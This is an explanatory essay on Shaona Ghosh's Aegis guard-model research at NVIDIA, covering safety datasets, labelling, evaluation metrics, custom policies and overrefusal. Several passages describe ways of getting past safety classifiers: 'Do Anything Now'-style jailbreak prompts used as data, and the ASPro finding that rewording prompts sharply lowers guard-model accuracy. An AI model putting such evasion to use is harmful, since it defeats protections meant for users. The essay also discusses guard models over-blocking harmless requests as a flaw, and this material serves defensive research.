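# Shaona Ghosh's views on LLM guardrails, open safety data and their limits

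## Shaona Ghosh's work and what a guard model does

A guard model is a language model that reads a prompt or a response and labels it safe or unsafe, often naming the kind of harm. Companies that build chatbots on large language models (LLMs) run one alongside the model that writes the answers. Shaona Ghosh, a researcher at the chip and software company NVIDIA, led the work on Aegis, a family of guard models, and on the labelled conversations used to train them. The two Aegis papers, from 2024 and 2025, also take positions on whether safety data should be open, how much of the labelling people should do, who should set the rules, and how much harmless conversation a filter may block by mistake.

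In July 2025, Shaona Ghosh was a Senior Research Scientist at NVIDIA, working on AI safety and leading efforts in LLM content moderation, according to her biography in *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025). She had previously spent six years at Apple working on safety, robustness and privacy, done postdoctoral research at Cambridge and Oxford, and earned her doctorate at the University of Southampton in collaboration with UCL. The biography also lists her as chairing the AI Risk and Reliability workstream at MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. MLCommons' undated page on the working group, *AI Risk & Reliability*, lists Joaquin Vanschoren and Peter Mattson as its chairs and does not mention her, so she may have held a different post in the group or have since left it.

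### One request through a guarded application

A chatbot can use a guard model to check both the user's request and the main model's answer. The application first sends the request to the guard model, and forwards it to the main model if the label is safe. Once the main model has written an answer, the application sends the request and answer together to the guard model, and shows the user the answer if that label is safe too. The developer decides whether an unsafe label at either point makes the application block the exchange, add a warning, or let it pass and keep a record. NVIDIA's *Improving Content Safety with NemoGuard NIMs* walks developers through a set-up in which an 8-billion-parameter guard model checks the text and a separate 30-billion-parameter model writes the answers.

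"Guardrails" covers all the checks around a language model in an application, including a guard model. *LLM Safety* (2025), the content-safety slides from a tutorial at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), lists five kinds of rail in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. Input rails check what the user writes, and output rails check what the main model writes. A guard model is normally used for these two checks. The other three kinds steer the dialogue, screen documents the application retrieves, and check the tools the model calls. A rail can also alter text, for instance by masking personal details, and let the rest through.

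The same slides print a guard model's whole input. It opens with the task: rate the user's message and the agent's reply against a safety policy. Next comes a numbered list of categories (Violence, Sexual, Criminal Planning/Confessions, Guns and Illegal Weapons, and so on). Then comes the conversation, which in the example is a single request for a proposal to run a drug-trafficking operation in Shanghai. The input ends with a demand for output in JSON, a plain format that other software can read. A correct output would look something like this:

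```
{"User Safety": "unsafe",
 "Safety Categories": "Criminal Planning/Confessions, Controlled/Regulated Substances"}
```

There is no entry for the response because the main model hasn't answered yet. If the application let the request through and the main model declined it, the second check should return "unsafe" for the user and "safe" for the response. In the *AEGIS2.0* data (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a refusal counts as a safe response however bad the request was. A harmless question can also lead the main model to repeat something toxic it learned in training, and a filter that reads only prompts will miss it.

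Ghosh and her co-authors argue that the category names matter because software in production usually has to tell the user why it blocked a request, and the label "unsafe" alone doesn't give a reason.

In this design the categories are ordinary text in the prompt, so a developer can edit them. When Ghosh began this work, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API were closed classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) used a general language model that could take on new categories, but Meta has not released its training data. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) also objected to Llama Guard's categories, which did not separate sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, or violence from hate.

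### The terms, and how to read a score

Content moderation means deciding whether text breaks a set of rules and what to do about it. Alignment means training a model so that its behaviour follows intended values and rules. A guard model moderates content without changing how the main model is trained.

The risk taxonomy is the list of harm categories, and the safety policy is the set of written rules for what does and does not count as a violation in each one. For example, "Violence" is a category in a taxonomy, and the tutorial's sample policy for it prohibits text that helps people plan violence, encourages it, or describes it vividly enough to disturb a reader. People often treat the two as the same thing, but a guard model can work with the taxonomy alone. In the 2024 paper, the guard models built on Llama Guard received both the categories and the policy, while the one built on NVIDIA's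 43-billion-parameter NeMo model received only the category names.

Whether some text is safe or unsafe depends on who is asking and why. Aegis annotators could mark such cases Needs Caution. A "defensive" guard model is trained to treat Needs Caution as unsafe, and a "permissive" one is trained to treat it as safe. The choice affects overrefusal, which means blocking or declining harmless requests and which the Aegis papers call over-defensiveness. Common examples are questions about killing a mosquito or a Python process, which are harmless despite the word "killing".

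The Aegis annotators labelled whole conversations, but a guard model has to label each side separately. For Aegis 2.0, the researchers filled in the missing response labels with an LLM jury, a group of language models (three in this case) that decides each label by majority vote.

Nearly every comparison between guard models rests on a number called F1. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of violations that the model catches:

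F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 of 100 conversations contain violations, and a guard model flags 50 conversations, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and its recall is 30/40, or 0.75. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. The model has also blocked 20 of the 60 harmless conversations, which most businesses would find unacceptable.

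A second hypothetical guard model raises only 20 alarms, all of them correct. It blocks nobody by mistake but misses half the violations, so its precision is 1.0, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is again 0.67. A developer who sees only the F1 score cannot distinguish the two models. F1 also leaves out the harmless conversations that a model correctly lets through, which are probably the great majority on a real service.

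F1 depends, too, on where a model draws the line between safe and unsafe, and this affects how one reads the headline result of the first Aegis paper. On the Aegis test set, Llama Guard as Meta shipped it scored an F1 of 0.62. After further training on Aegis data, the defensive version scored 0.85. Ghosh and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over every possible cut-off, and that figure barely moved: 0.930 before, 0.941 after. OpenAI's moderation service shows the same thing more starkly, with 0.895 on the curve and 0.34 on F1. So the older tools could already rank these conversations from worse to better nearly as well as the new one. Much of the gain in F1 seems to come from putting the line where the Aegis annotators put it. That is worth having, since an application needs a yes or a no, but it is a smaller achievement than the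 F1 scores suggest. (Llama Guard also ran with Meta's own category list in this test, which may explain part of its low score.)

The model built on NeMo scored highest on that test set, at 0.89, although it was never given the written policy. But it is about six times the size of Llama Guard, so the result is weak evidence about whether the policy text helps.

### Where her views appear in print

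The record starts in April 2024 with the first Aegis paper, which has four authors and marks Ghosh as "Main Author" in a footnote. Besides the data and the guard models, it proposes a way to run several guard models at once, the "ensemble" of its subtitle. In each round, a controlling algorithm picks one guard model to rely on, then uses the size of that model's error to adjust how much it relies on each model. The paper measures success by regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss of the single best guard model chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds with K guard models, the expected regret grows no faster than a constant times √(T log K). With three models and 10,000 rounds, the square root is about 105, so the expected regret per round is at most about 0.01 times that constant, and this limit keeps shrinking as the number of rounds grows.

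The algorithm is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best guard model in the set, so if all three miss a new kind of attack, it will miss it too. It also needs to receive the loss after each round. The paper suggests a company's compliance staff as a source of this feedback, but they probably couldn't review every message on a busy service.

Aegis 2.0 followed in January 2025. It has seven authors and lists three of them (Ghosh, Prasoon Varshney and Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar) as "primary and equal contributors". The ACL Anthology's author page, *Shaona Ghosh*, lists the paper under NAACL 2025, the North American computational linguistics conference.

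*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, March 2025) presents a benchmark from MLCommons that grades chatbots on how well they resist hazardous prompts in 12 categories. The evaluator is an ensemble of language models that, much like guard models, are fine-tuned to judge whether a response breaks the rules. Ghosh is the first of about a hundred authors.

The tutorial, which ACL's *Tutorials* (2025) lists for the afternoon of 27 July 2025, has ten authors, including Ghosh. Its content-safety slides are the fullest statement of the whole approach, but nothing supports crediting them to her in particular. One person evidently presented that part, since the slides include a first-person disclaimer and mention "my colleague", but they do not name the presenter. The schedule on the tutorial's website, ACL's *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), gives content moderation half an hour and lists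 no speaker either. The slides therefore count as the tutorial's position, though the disclaimer says the sample policies do not represent the presenters' views.

Her other recent papers in the Anthology cover a wider range of topics. CantTalkAboutThis (2024), on which she was third of five authors, is a dataset for keeping chatbots on their assigned topic, and the Aegis 2.0 team later drew on it. SafeSteer (2025), on which she was first of four, is a method for steering a model's internal activity toward safe answers without retraining it. CultureGuard (2025), on which she was seventh of eleven, extended the Aegis 2.0 data to more languages and produced the guard model in NVIDIA's walk-through. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, that model covers 23 categories and nine languages. GeoSAFE (2025) is about the risks of location data, and PROBE (2026) is about detecting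 false statements in model output.

The 2026 paper most directly relevant to Aegis is ASPro, by Yusuke Hirota, Ghosh, Yu-Chiang Frank Wang and Ryo Hachiuma. They built a system that rewrites prompts without changing their meaning, and tested 13 guard models on the rewritten prompts. The models' average F1 fell from 77.83 to 40.25 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The researchers suggest that safety training may teach guard models to react more to a prompt's phrasing than to its meaning.

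All of these works have co-authors. No interview, talk or blog post by Ghosh alone has come to light, so no statement on these questions is certainly hers alone. Signing a paper shows that an author was willing to stand behind its claims in public, but not who wrote a given sentence, how confident each author was, or what someone gave up to reach an agreed text. NVIDIA also publishes the guard models that the Aegis papers describe, and a company paper is unlikely to include doubts about the company's own product.

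The papers are all weak evidence of Ghosh's own opinions, but a four-author paper that names her as main author is much better evidence than AILuminate, whose design an open working group settled by consensus. Overlaps between author lists also help a little. Ghosh, Varshney and Christopher Parisien, who manages NVIDIA's research in this area, co-wrote both Aegis papers, so an argument that recurs in the two could have started with any of them. Ghosh and Parisien also worked on SafeSteer, but Varshney did not. Ghosh is the only author ASPro shares with either Aegis paper. Whatever she thinks of guard models now, she has co-written work with strong evidence that rewording alone can defeat many of them.

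## Open, commercially usable data and the people who label it

A team that wants to correct a guard model's mistakes needs the model's training data. If the model keeps missing veiled requests for help with self-harm, outsiders who have the data can count how many such requests it contains, fix wrong labels, add better examples and retrain the model. Without the data, they have to guess what went wrong. Ghosh and colleagues make this complaint about Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, whose makers kept the training data private.

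Ghosh and her co-authors argue that companies can't use much of the public safety data because models with usage restrictions generated the text. Their main example is WildGuardMix, the 92,000-item dataset behind a strong guard model called WildGuard. GPT-4 generated 85% of its training split, and OpenAI's terms limit what customers may build with its models' output. ToxicChat has the same problem indirectly, because its answers come from Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. BeaverTails has human labels in 14 harm categories, but its answers come from Alpaca-7B, which was trained on text that OpenAI models generated. These restrictions may not concern a university, but a company using the data in a product it sells would face legal uncertainty.

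These are NVIDIA researchers' readings of other people's licences, and lawyers could argue over whether a safety filter competes with GPT-4. But the doubt alone may keep companies from using the data, because their lawyers can tell engineers to avoid a dataset without being sure that it is off limits. The best public data would then be no help to anyone who runs a commercial chatbot.

The Aegis 2.0 team also criticizes WildGuardMix for containing little on child sexual abuse or on suicide and self-harm. Their own data initially had little on these topics too. In the 2024 paper, Ghosh and colleagues count 66 items under sexual content involving minors and 190 under suicide and self-harm, out of about 26,000.

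### What NVIDIA released

The team promised a licence that permits commercial use, and NVIDIA seems to have kept the promise. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety NIM* describes the Aegis 2.0 data, now called Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, as publicly available under a "commercially friendly license". Mindgard's *AI Safety Datasets*, a list of the public data the AI-testing company uses, gives the licence as CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use if the user credits the source. Users of the guard model trained on the data must accept a separate NVIDIA licence and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1.

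Ghosh and her co-authors also wrote that they would carefully monitor access to the data. That seems hard to do for long, because the licence lets every recipient pass on copies.

Mindgard counts 33,416 items in the release. The published paper reports 34,248, and an earlier version that Ghosh and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference reported 30,947, so anyone comparing results needs to know which version was used.

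### Prompts, answers and annotators

The first Aegis dataset took its prompts from Anthropic's public data on harmlessness. For Aegis 2.0, the team added three more sources: "Do Anything Now"-style jailbreak prompts, Do-Not-Answer, and a set from AI-assisted red-teaming. The team says its prompts come from real-world interactions, unlike those in synthetic datasets, although that description only loosely fits the red-teaming set.

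Mistral-7B, an open model with little safety training, then generated the answers. The team wanted a mix of harmful and harmless responses, and Mistral often complied with harmful requests. But newer chatbots usually refuse such requests, and a guard model trained on few refusals may not classify them as safe. So the team used Gemma-2-27B to generate 5,200 refusals, using several strategies such as explaining the consequences or offering a different kind of help. The paper's 34,248 items consist of 16,880 prompts without answers, 12,168 prompts with Mistral's answers, and those 5,200 refusals.

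People labelled everything except the refusals. About twelve annotators, all living in the United States, worked on the project at any time. Four had engineering backgrounds and eight came from creative writing. They were paid professionals who volunteered for this project, signed an acknowledgement that they would see adult content, and had regular one-to-one meetings in which they could say they wanted to stop. At least three people labelled each item, without seeing one another's answers. Reviewers audited 10–15% of each batch and sent corrections back with explanations.

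The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. That would be rather good if they had to choose the same category from the full list, but mediocre if they only had to agree on whether the text was safe, since two people labelling at random would do that about half the time. Some disagreement was probably inevitable, because one cue in the written instructions was whether the text made the annotator feel uncomfortable.

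Both Aegis papers report 86,736 annotations, and the same number of annotators, 11 batches and 74% figure. The annotation total can't be right for both. In the April 2024 paper, it covers 26,541 items, or about 3.3 labels each. Aegis 2.0 has 29,048 human-labelled items, and three labels for each would come to 87,144, which is more than the reported total.

The team most likely kept the original human labels, added about 2,500 items, and reused the old paragraph. The label counts fit this. Between the two papers, items labelled safe rose only from 10,085 to 10,196, while unsafe ones rose from roughly 12,600 to 15,012, as expected from adding jailbreaks and other hostile prompts. Aegis 2.0 is therefore mostly a relabelled and extended Aegis, and treating the two as separate human judgements of what is harmful would count the same people's judgements twice.

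### The jury and the standard it had to meet

Annotators labelled whole conversations because judging the prompt and response separately would have been too cumbersome. If they called a conversation safe, both the prompt and the response were labelled safe. If they called it unsafe, the prompt was labelled unsafe, on the reasoning that it was either harmful itself or had drawn out a harmful answer. As a result, a harmless question that Mistral answered harmfully goes into the training data as an unsafe prompt.

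The response in an unsafe conversation could still be a refusal, so the LLM jury of Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B labeled it. To measure what the jury contributed, the team trained the same model on three sets of response labels. The scores below are F1 scores.

| Source of response labels | Prompts, OpenAI set | Prompts, WildGuardTest | Responses, WildGuardTest | Responses, XSTest | Average |
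|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation labels | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.653 |
| Jury, core categories only | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.789 | 0.787 |
| Jury, full category list | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.771 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| WildGuard | 0.790 | 0.821 | 0.758 | 0.926 | 0.824 |

The paper is inconsistent about which jury row can fairly be compared with the first line. One table lists the 0.653 under the core-category model, but another table's caption implies that this score came from a model using the full list. The choice makes little difference, because the jury adds 0.13 in one case and 0.15 in the other. Nearly all of the gain is on responses. Without the jury, the model had learned to label a refusal unsafe whenever the request was bad.

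WildGuard's labels did better still, and a footnote explains that licensing restrictions kept the team from using them in the dataset. Instead they used WildGuard to choose the jury. They had four candidate models and eight versions of the instructions, ran them on 2,000 random items, and kept the combination whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. (The fourth candidate, NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4-340B, lost its place because it mostly repeated the two Mistral models.)

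GPT-4 wrote most of WildGuard's training data, and WildGuard was the standard for choosing the jury of models that labelled the responses in Aegis 2.0. This weakens the claim that Aegis 2.0 depends only on commercially usable models. WildGuard's influence is small, since choosing from a short list of models and instructions passes on very little information, and none of its labels went into the dataset, so the claim may well hold up legally.

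The larger, scientific problem is that if WildGuard misjudges some kind of response, this procedure favours jurors that make the same mistake, and the procedure can't detect it. A few hundred responses labelled by the human annotators would have been a better standard.

### How the resulting model compares

Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared it with other guard models on the same four tests.

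| Test (F1) | Aegis 2.0 model | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, OpenAI set | 0.770 | 0.788 | 0.721 |
| Prompts, WildGuardTest | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| Responses, WildGuardTest | 0.757 | 0.700 | 0.754 |
| Responses, XSTest | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Average printed in the paper | 0.808 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Average of the four scores | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.828 |

The printed average for Llama Guard 3 8B doesn't match its four scores, which average 0.790. The averages for the smaller and older Llama Guard models and for OpenAI's service are also off, perhaps because they include a fifth test left out of the final table. With the corrected figure, the Aegis model still beats Llama Guard on average, as the paper claims, but its lead shrinks from 0.044 to 0.018. Llama Guard scores higher on two of the four tests, and the two where the Aegis model scores higher are both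 on WildGuardTest.

The comparison with WildGuard is more impressive. The Aegis model scores within 0.02 of it after training on about a third as much data, with no text from GPT-4. The paper notes that three of the four tests favour WildGuard. Before any training on Aegis data, the same Llama model averaged 0.738. So a company that insists on clean licences loses little accuracy and gets category labels that WildGuardMix lacks.

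On its own test set, Aegis 2.0, the Aegis model scores 0.868 on prompts and 0.866 on responses, against 0.819 and 0.835 for WildGuard. A later paper that Ghosh co-wrote, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard now leads NVIDIA's newest guard model there by 0.01 on each measure, with scores of 0.87 and 0.86.

The Aegis 2.0 team lists several weaknesses. Apart from the refusals, every answer comes from one small model, so the guard model was trained on only one style of harmful writing. The data has few examples of threats or of sexual content about minors, and the team said it was collecting more of both. The data is mainly in English. The jury models may have absorbed biases about gender, race or culture from their training, and the annotators may have added their own.

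### From human labels to generated data

NVIDIA addressed the language problem by generating data. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) turned the English set into 386,661 items in nine languages without human input. One model picks out items tied to a particular culture. Another, Mixtral-8x22B, adapts them to the target culture, so that a request for a joke about Jews becomes a request for a joke about Sardars (Sikh men) in the Indian version. Google Translate then translates the text into the target language and back into English, and a guard model trained on Aegis 2.0 discards any item whose safety label has changed in the process.

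That last filter catches bad translations, but it also preserves the original judgements about harm. The rewriting step must keep each item's level of harm the same, and a jury discards rewritten items whose label no longer matches the original. An item that is safe for Americans but dangerous for Thais will therefore tend to be discarded. Insulting a king, for example, is trivial in the United States but a serious crime in Thailand. Joshi and his co-authors concede that their fixed categories may miss harms specific to a culture.

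The new jury is also in tension with the licensing argument. One of its four members is PolyGuard-Qwen, yet the same paper warns that PolyGuard could be commercially risky because it relies on labels from GPT-4o, and describes PolyGuard's dataset as non-commercial. The Aegis 2.0 team had been wary of relying on WildGuard for a similar reason, but here PolyGuard-Qwen votes directly on which items stay in the dataset.

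Generating training data improved the guard model's benchmark scores. Averaged over eight tests (on a scale of 0 to 100), the English-only model scored 64.22 and a version trained on plain translations scored 81.69. Cultural rewriting raised the average to 82.78, and synthetic jailbreaks plus further filtering raised it to 84.17, slightly above PolyGuard-Qwen's 83.10. Most of the gain came from translation, and the cultural step that gives the method its name added about one point. GPT-4o rated the rewrites 3.74 out of 5, and the researchers found that some were superficial or left the text unchanged.

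NVIDIA has trained other models on generated text too. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), it trained Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B on reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote about the Aegis 2.0 items.

Open release did let other people build on this work. For *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) at L3Cube-Labs in Pune machine-translated NVIDIA's multilingual data into ten Indic languages and trained a guard model on two modest graphics cards through the online service Kaggle. Their model beat NVIDIA's by about 0.056 F1 in the languages they compared. This is good evidence for the open-data argument, since nobody could have done it with Llama Guard's private data. It isn't quite an outside test, because Raviraj Joshi co-wrote both papers.

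The IndicGuard paper reports that its model never blocked a harmless prompt on XSTest, which has 250 of them. But the reported percentages fit a run in which 449 of the 450 prompts counted as unsafe, so the perfect score seems to rest on a single harmless prompt.

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (October 2026) ran a harder test in *BanglaShield*. They gave three multilingual guard models the same unsafe requests in Bangla script and in Latin letters, which many Bangla speakers use online. IndicGuard let through 30.3% of the requests in Bangla script and 62.9% in Latin letters. For PolyGuard-Qwen, the figures were 32.7% and 60.4%. Translation software writes Bangla in its standard script, so a guard model trained on translations has probably had few examples of Bangla in Latin letters.

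Generated data could fix that gap. Kabir and colleagues used a model to respell their training prompts in Latin letters, and their small classifier then missed 1% or less of unsafe prompts in every form of writing. It had an advantage, because its training prompts came from the same sources as the test prompts. But someone still had to know how Bangla speakers write in order to decide what to generate.

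François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about open safety tools in general in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report from a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. They argue that openness lets outsiders inspect a filter and adapt it to their own culture, while closed services often withhold even the probability scores needed to evaluate them properly. They also say that the communities most affected by AI harms have too little say in the work. CultureGuard's data is open to inspection and adaptation, but its method was designed to avoid consulting these communities.

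Open data can also help attackers. Singh and colleagues warn that published examples may show people what a guard model does and doesn't flag, or help them train models to disguise harmful content. François and colleagues borrow an argument from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get them anyway. This is a reasonable assumption for a dataset of mostly familiar requests, but a weaker one for examples chosen because they get past a particular filter.

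For its 2026 model, which also checks images, NVIDIA went back to human annotators. They labelled real photographs, because earlier image datasets relied on synthetic pictures that were often blurry and lacked the cultural detail of real ones. One annotator labelled each item, and the labels then went through a quality check and a random audit of 10%. This is cheaper than collecting three labels per item, as Aegis did, but it doesn't measure how often annotators disagree. Singh and colleagues made open weights and open training data the first requirement of the project. They released most of the data they used, but had to hold some back because of licensing and privacy restrictions.

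## Rules fitted to each deployment and the cost of blocking too much

A war game studio and a children's book publisher will want a chatbot to block different things, so Ghosh and colleagues treat their list of harm categories as a starting point. A developer can edit the categories in the prompt and choose how strictly the guard model treats doubtful text.

### How the list came about

In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues started with the categories that OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective API and Llama Guard had in common. They reasoned that these shared categories cover the most relevant risks and make guard models easier to compare. For Aegis 2.0, they also drew on the MLCommons safety benchmark. They took Profanity and Threat from Perspective and expanded the Criminal Planning category to include confessions, because a user who tells a chatbot about one crime may be about to commit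 a worse one.

They split other categories because they expected customers to want to moderate them separately. Sexual content involving minors became its own category, and so did harassment, which other lists often combine with hate. A site for adult fiction, for example, would allow most sexual content but never any involving minors, and a single "Sexual" category can't express that rule.

When unsafe content fitted no category, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. The researchers sorted these entries into nine more categories, such as malware, fraud, manipulation, unauthorized advice and copyright. Annotators could also pick from a set of candidate categories, and their instructions linked to examples, so the researchers are only partly right to present this as a way to discover risks without listing them all beforehand. The 2024 paper counts 132 items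 under "Other", an average of only about 15 for each of the nine new categories.

The list has kept changing since. Economic harm was one of the nine in 2024, manipulation replaced it in 2025, and Singh and colleagues put economic harm back in 2026. The abstract of the Aegis 2.0 paper calls the taxonomy "comprehensive", but the appendix says, "We do not claim that our taxonomy and safety policy are comprehensive". The appendix seems right. The slides from the 2025 tutorial, *LLM Safety Overview*, mention another taxonomy with 314 risks.

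According to the slides, such lists also shouldn't be too long, and two risks are worth separating only if they need different mitigation. Sexual content about minors clearly passes this test. So does the suicide category, because the written policy calls for pointing people to health resources, which a plain refusal doesn't do. It's harder to see what a developer would do differently about a threat, a violent message and a harassing one.

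It is also unclear how well the model tells neighbouring categories apart. Ghosh and colleagues report that it names the right category up to 94% of the time, but they count any category within the same broad theme as right. If OpenAI's label is violence, for instance, "Guns and Illegal Weapons" counts as correct.

### Do longer lists and fuller definitions help?

The Aegis 2.0 team trained the same model with three versions of the category text. One had only the names of the 12 core categories, another added a full written definition of each, and another listed all the names, including the nine fine-grained ones. The safe and unsafe labels were identical. These are average F1 scores on four outside tests:

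| Category text in the prompt | Before adding refusals to the data | After adding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Core names only | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| Core names with full definitions | 0.793 | 0.812 |
| All names, including fine-grained | 0.803 | 0.808 |

Before refusals were added to the training data, the fine-grained category names raised the average score from 0.787 to 0.803. The researchers attribute the gain to the phishing, malware and similar risks in WildGuard's test data. But the two WildGuard scores each rose by less than 0.02, while the score rose by 0.058 on XSTest responses and fell by 0.030 on OpenAI's set. The advantage disappeared once refusals were added. The longer list still lets an application give users a more specific reason for blocking them, but there is little evidence that it makes the model better at spotting unsafe text.

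The result of training with full definitions matters more for custom rules. Most definitions cover both what is disallowed and what is allowed. Under Violence, for example, a chatbot can discuss violent historical events but should not help people plan violence. Training with these definitions took an hour per epoch instead of 12 minutes, and it didn't consistently beat training with category names alone. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Llama already has enough world knowledge to recognize a hazard from its name.

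That is convenient for a company with ordinary rules. But a company writes its own definition of violence because it means something unusual by the word, and a model that relies on the category's name may ignore the definition. We can't tell from this experiment whether that happens, because the test labels follow the rules of OpenAI and the other dataset makers. A model that followed the Aegis definitions perfectly would lose points wherever the rules differ.

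### Teaching a model to follow new rules

To help the model adapt, the team added training data from CantTalkAboutThis, the dataset for keeping chatbots on topic. It has 1,080 dialogues in nine domains. The assistant gets detailed instructions, for example to help someone book an eye exam, and the user sometimes strays from the task. In a dialogue about foreign exchange, the user asks about the bank's community outreach. The model has to decide whether the assistant should answer or deflect. This resembles content moderation, but the rules change with each scenario, so memorising a fixed list of harms doesn't help.

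The team then wrote four new categories and tested the model on synthetic prompts. With the topic-following dialogues, F1 rose from 0.895 to 0.941 on medical advice, from 0.875 to 0.890 on legal advice, from 0.722 to 0.748 on financial advice, and from 0.699 to 0.772 on requests for explicit images.

All four scores improved, which is encouraging, but the categories weren't entirely new, since the full Aegis list already includes "Unauthorized Advice" and "Sexual". The team also seems to have trained the topic-following version with full definitions and the other with names only, so the dialogues may not explain all of the improvement.

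A policy that contradicts the usual rules is a harder test. *LLM Safety Overview* includes two sample policies. A game studio allows slurs, blood and dead bodies, but no severed limbs. It also allows hostility toward a nationality when the story involves a war, but no hatred based on religion, race or sex. A publisher of children's books in Arab and Islamic countries wants "going for a drink" to mean coffee or juice. A guard model has to allow the studio much of the content it learned to block, and has to object to a trip to a bar in the publisher's books. The slides say that "Custom safety remains an open problem" and predict that the best general-purpose models will do better at it than specialised guard models.

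They also describe a simpler scheme, from a project called BingoGuard, that divides each category into four levels of severity. A school might allow only level 1, and a maker of games for adults might allow up to level 3. This would be easier to train and test, but it can't express the studio's distinction between nationality and religion.

Three members of the Aegis 2.0 team, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), tested guard models on policies like these in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on explanations generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so that it would write out its reasoning before giving a label. They used two tests of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. DynaGuardrail's rules, such as bans on tax advice, fit well with ordinary safety training, while CoSA includes policies that permit things guard models normally block.

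| Model (F1) | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without safety training | 0.746 | 0.822 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.874 | 0.800 |
| Trained on WildGuardMix, no reasoning | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Trained on 5,000 WildGuardMix items, with reasoning | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| The same, plus topic-following dialogues | 0.881 | 0.909 |

Aegis 2.0 did much better than plain Llama on DynaGuardrail, but no better on CoSA and perhaps slightly worse, although CoSA scores can vary by about 0.02 between runs. So the original Aegis recipe taught the model a set of rules without making it better at accepting contrary ones. Reasoning improved results on CoSA, and adding topic-following dialogues improved them further. This is stronger evidence for using the dialogues than the original Aegis experiment, because the versions with and without them both wrote out their reasoning.

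Reasoning takes time, however. Sreedhar and colleagues measured 0.019 seconds per item without it and about 170% more with it. Limiting the explanation to one sentence cut the extra time to 35%, but the CoSA score fell to 0.837. Adding topic-following dialogues raised the one-sentence version's score to 0.867. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, the company's small reasoning model uses the same combination and takes a custom policy as part of its input.

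Reasoning helps less in the newest model that Ghosh has co-written a paper on. The model, from Singh and colleagues, lets developers supply either a free-form policy or their own list of categories, and turn reasoning on or off for each request. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on CoSA's game-studio policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on its film policy. Across all the custom-policy tests, F1 averaged 0.85 with or without reasoning, slightly above the 0.83 of the best competitor, IBM's Granite Guardian. A developer would have to label some examples to find out which setting suits a new policy.

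Standard rules may not require reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) presents a classifier with 395 million parameters that matches a far larger reasoning model on standard benchmarks. When few false alarms are allowed, the classifier catches far more unsafe text than the larger model does. But its inputs were a few hundred tokens long, and the children's publisher's policy alone would probably fill that space.

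Two other projects use reasoning selectively. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks a message against each policy separately and writes out its reasoning only for the policies it predicts will be difficult. The model in *SingGuard* (2026) can also answer quickly or reason at length, and its training data includes the same content labeled differently under different rules. The Aegis data has nothing like this, because annotators judged every item under one policy. I expect such pairs to teach policy-following better than more items under a single policy, since the model can't get both labels right without reading the rules.

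The strongest evidence that guard models don't follow the policies they are given comes from a study of social media posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under the platform's own rules and gave several models different amounts of the policy. More detail improved the F1 scores of general-purpose models by up to 25%. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on randomly chosen posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

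This task was unfamiliar to Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen chatbot conversations. But the study has an advantage over the Aegis experiment with definitions, because the people who labelled the posts used the same rules that the models received. Under those conditions, detailed rules help a model that takes them as input.

### Needs Caution and the two versions of Llama Guard

In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues called over-defensiveness, where a guard model blocks too much, "a big problem in safety systems" and said that a quick refusal often makes an assistant less helpful. They introduced the Needs Caution label so that annotators wouldn't have to call doubtful text unsafe. About 13% of the human-labelled items in each Aegis dataset received it.

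The Aegis 2.0 paper gives the example of a chat assistant for gamers, whose users would tolerate more dark humour and dramatic language than users of a business product. The game company could treat content labelled Needs Caution as safe, while the business could treat it as unsafe.

This is a crude control. The label covers text that lacks context, such as "Off-course you want to hurt me!", a sample from the annotators' instructions. It also covers text that is merely rude or immoral, or that an annotator wasn't sure about. A game company might want to allow dark humour but look into possible threats, and this setting can't separate the two. The company also can't use it to be relaxed about violence and strict about self-harm. A written policy can make these distinctions, if the model follows it.

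The 2024 paper compares both versions with the original Llama Guard:

| Test | Llama Guard | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set (F1) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
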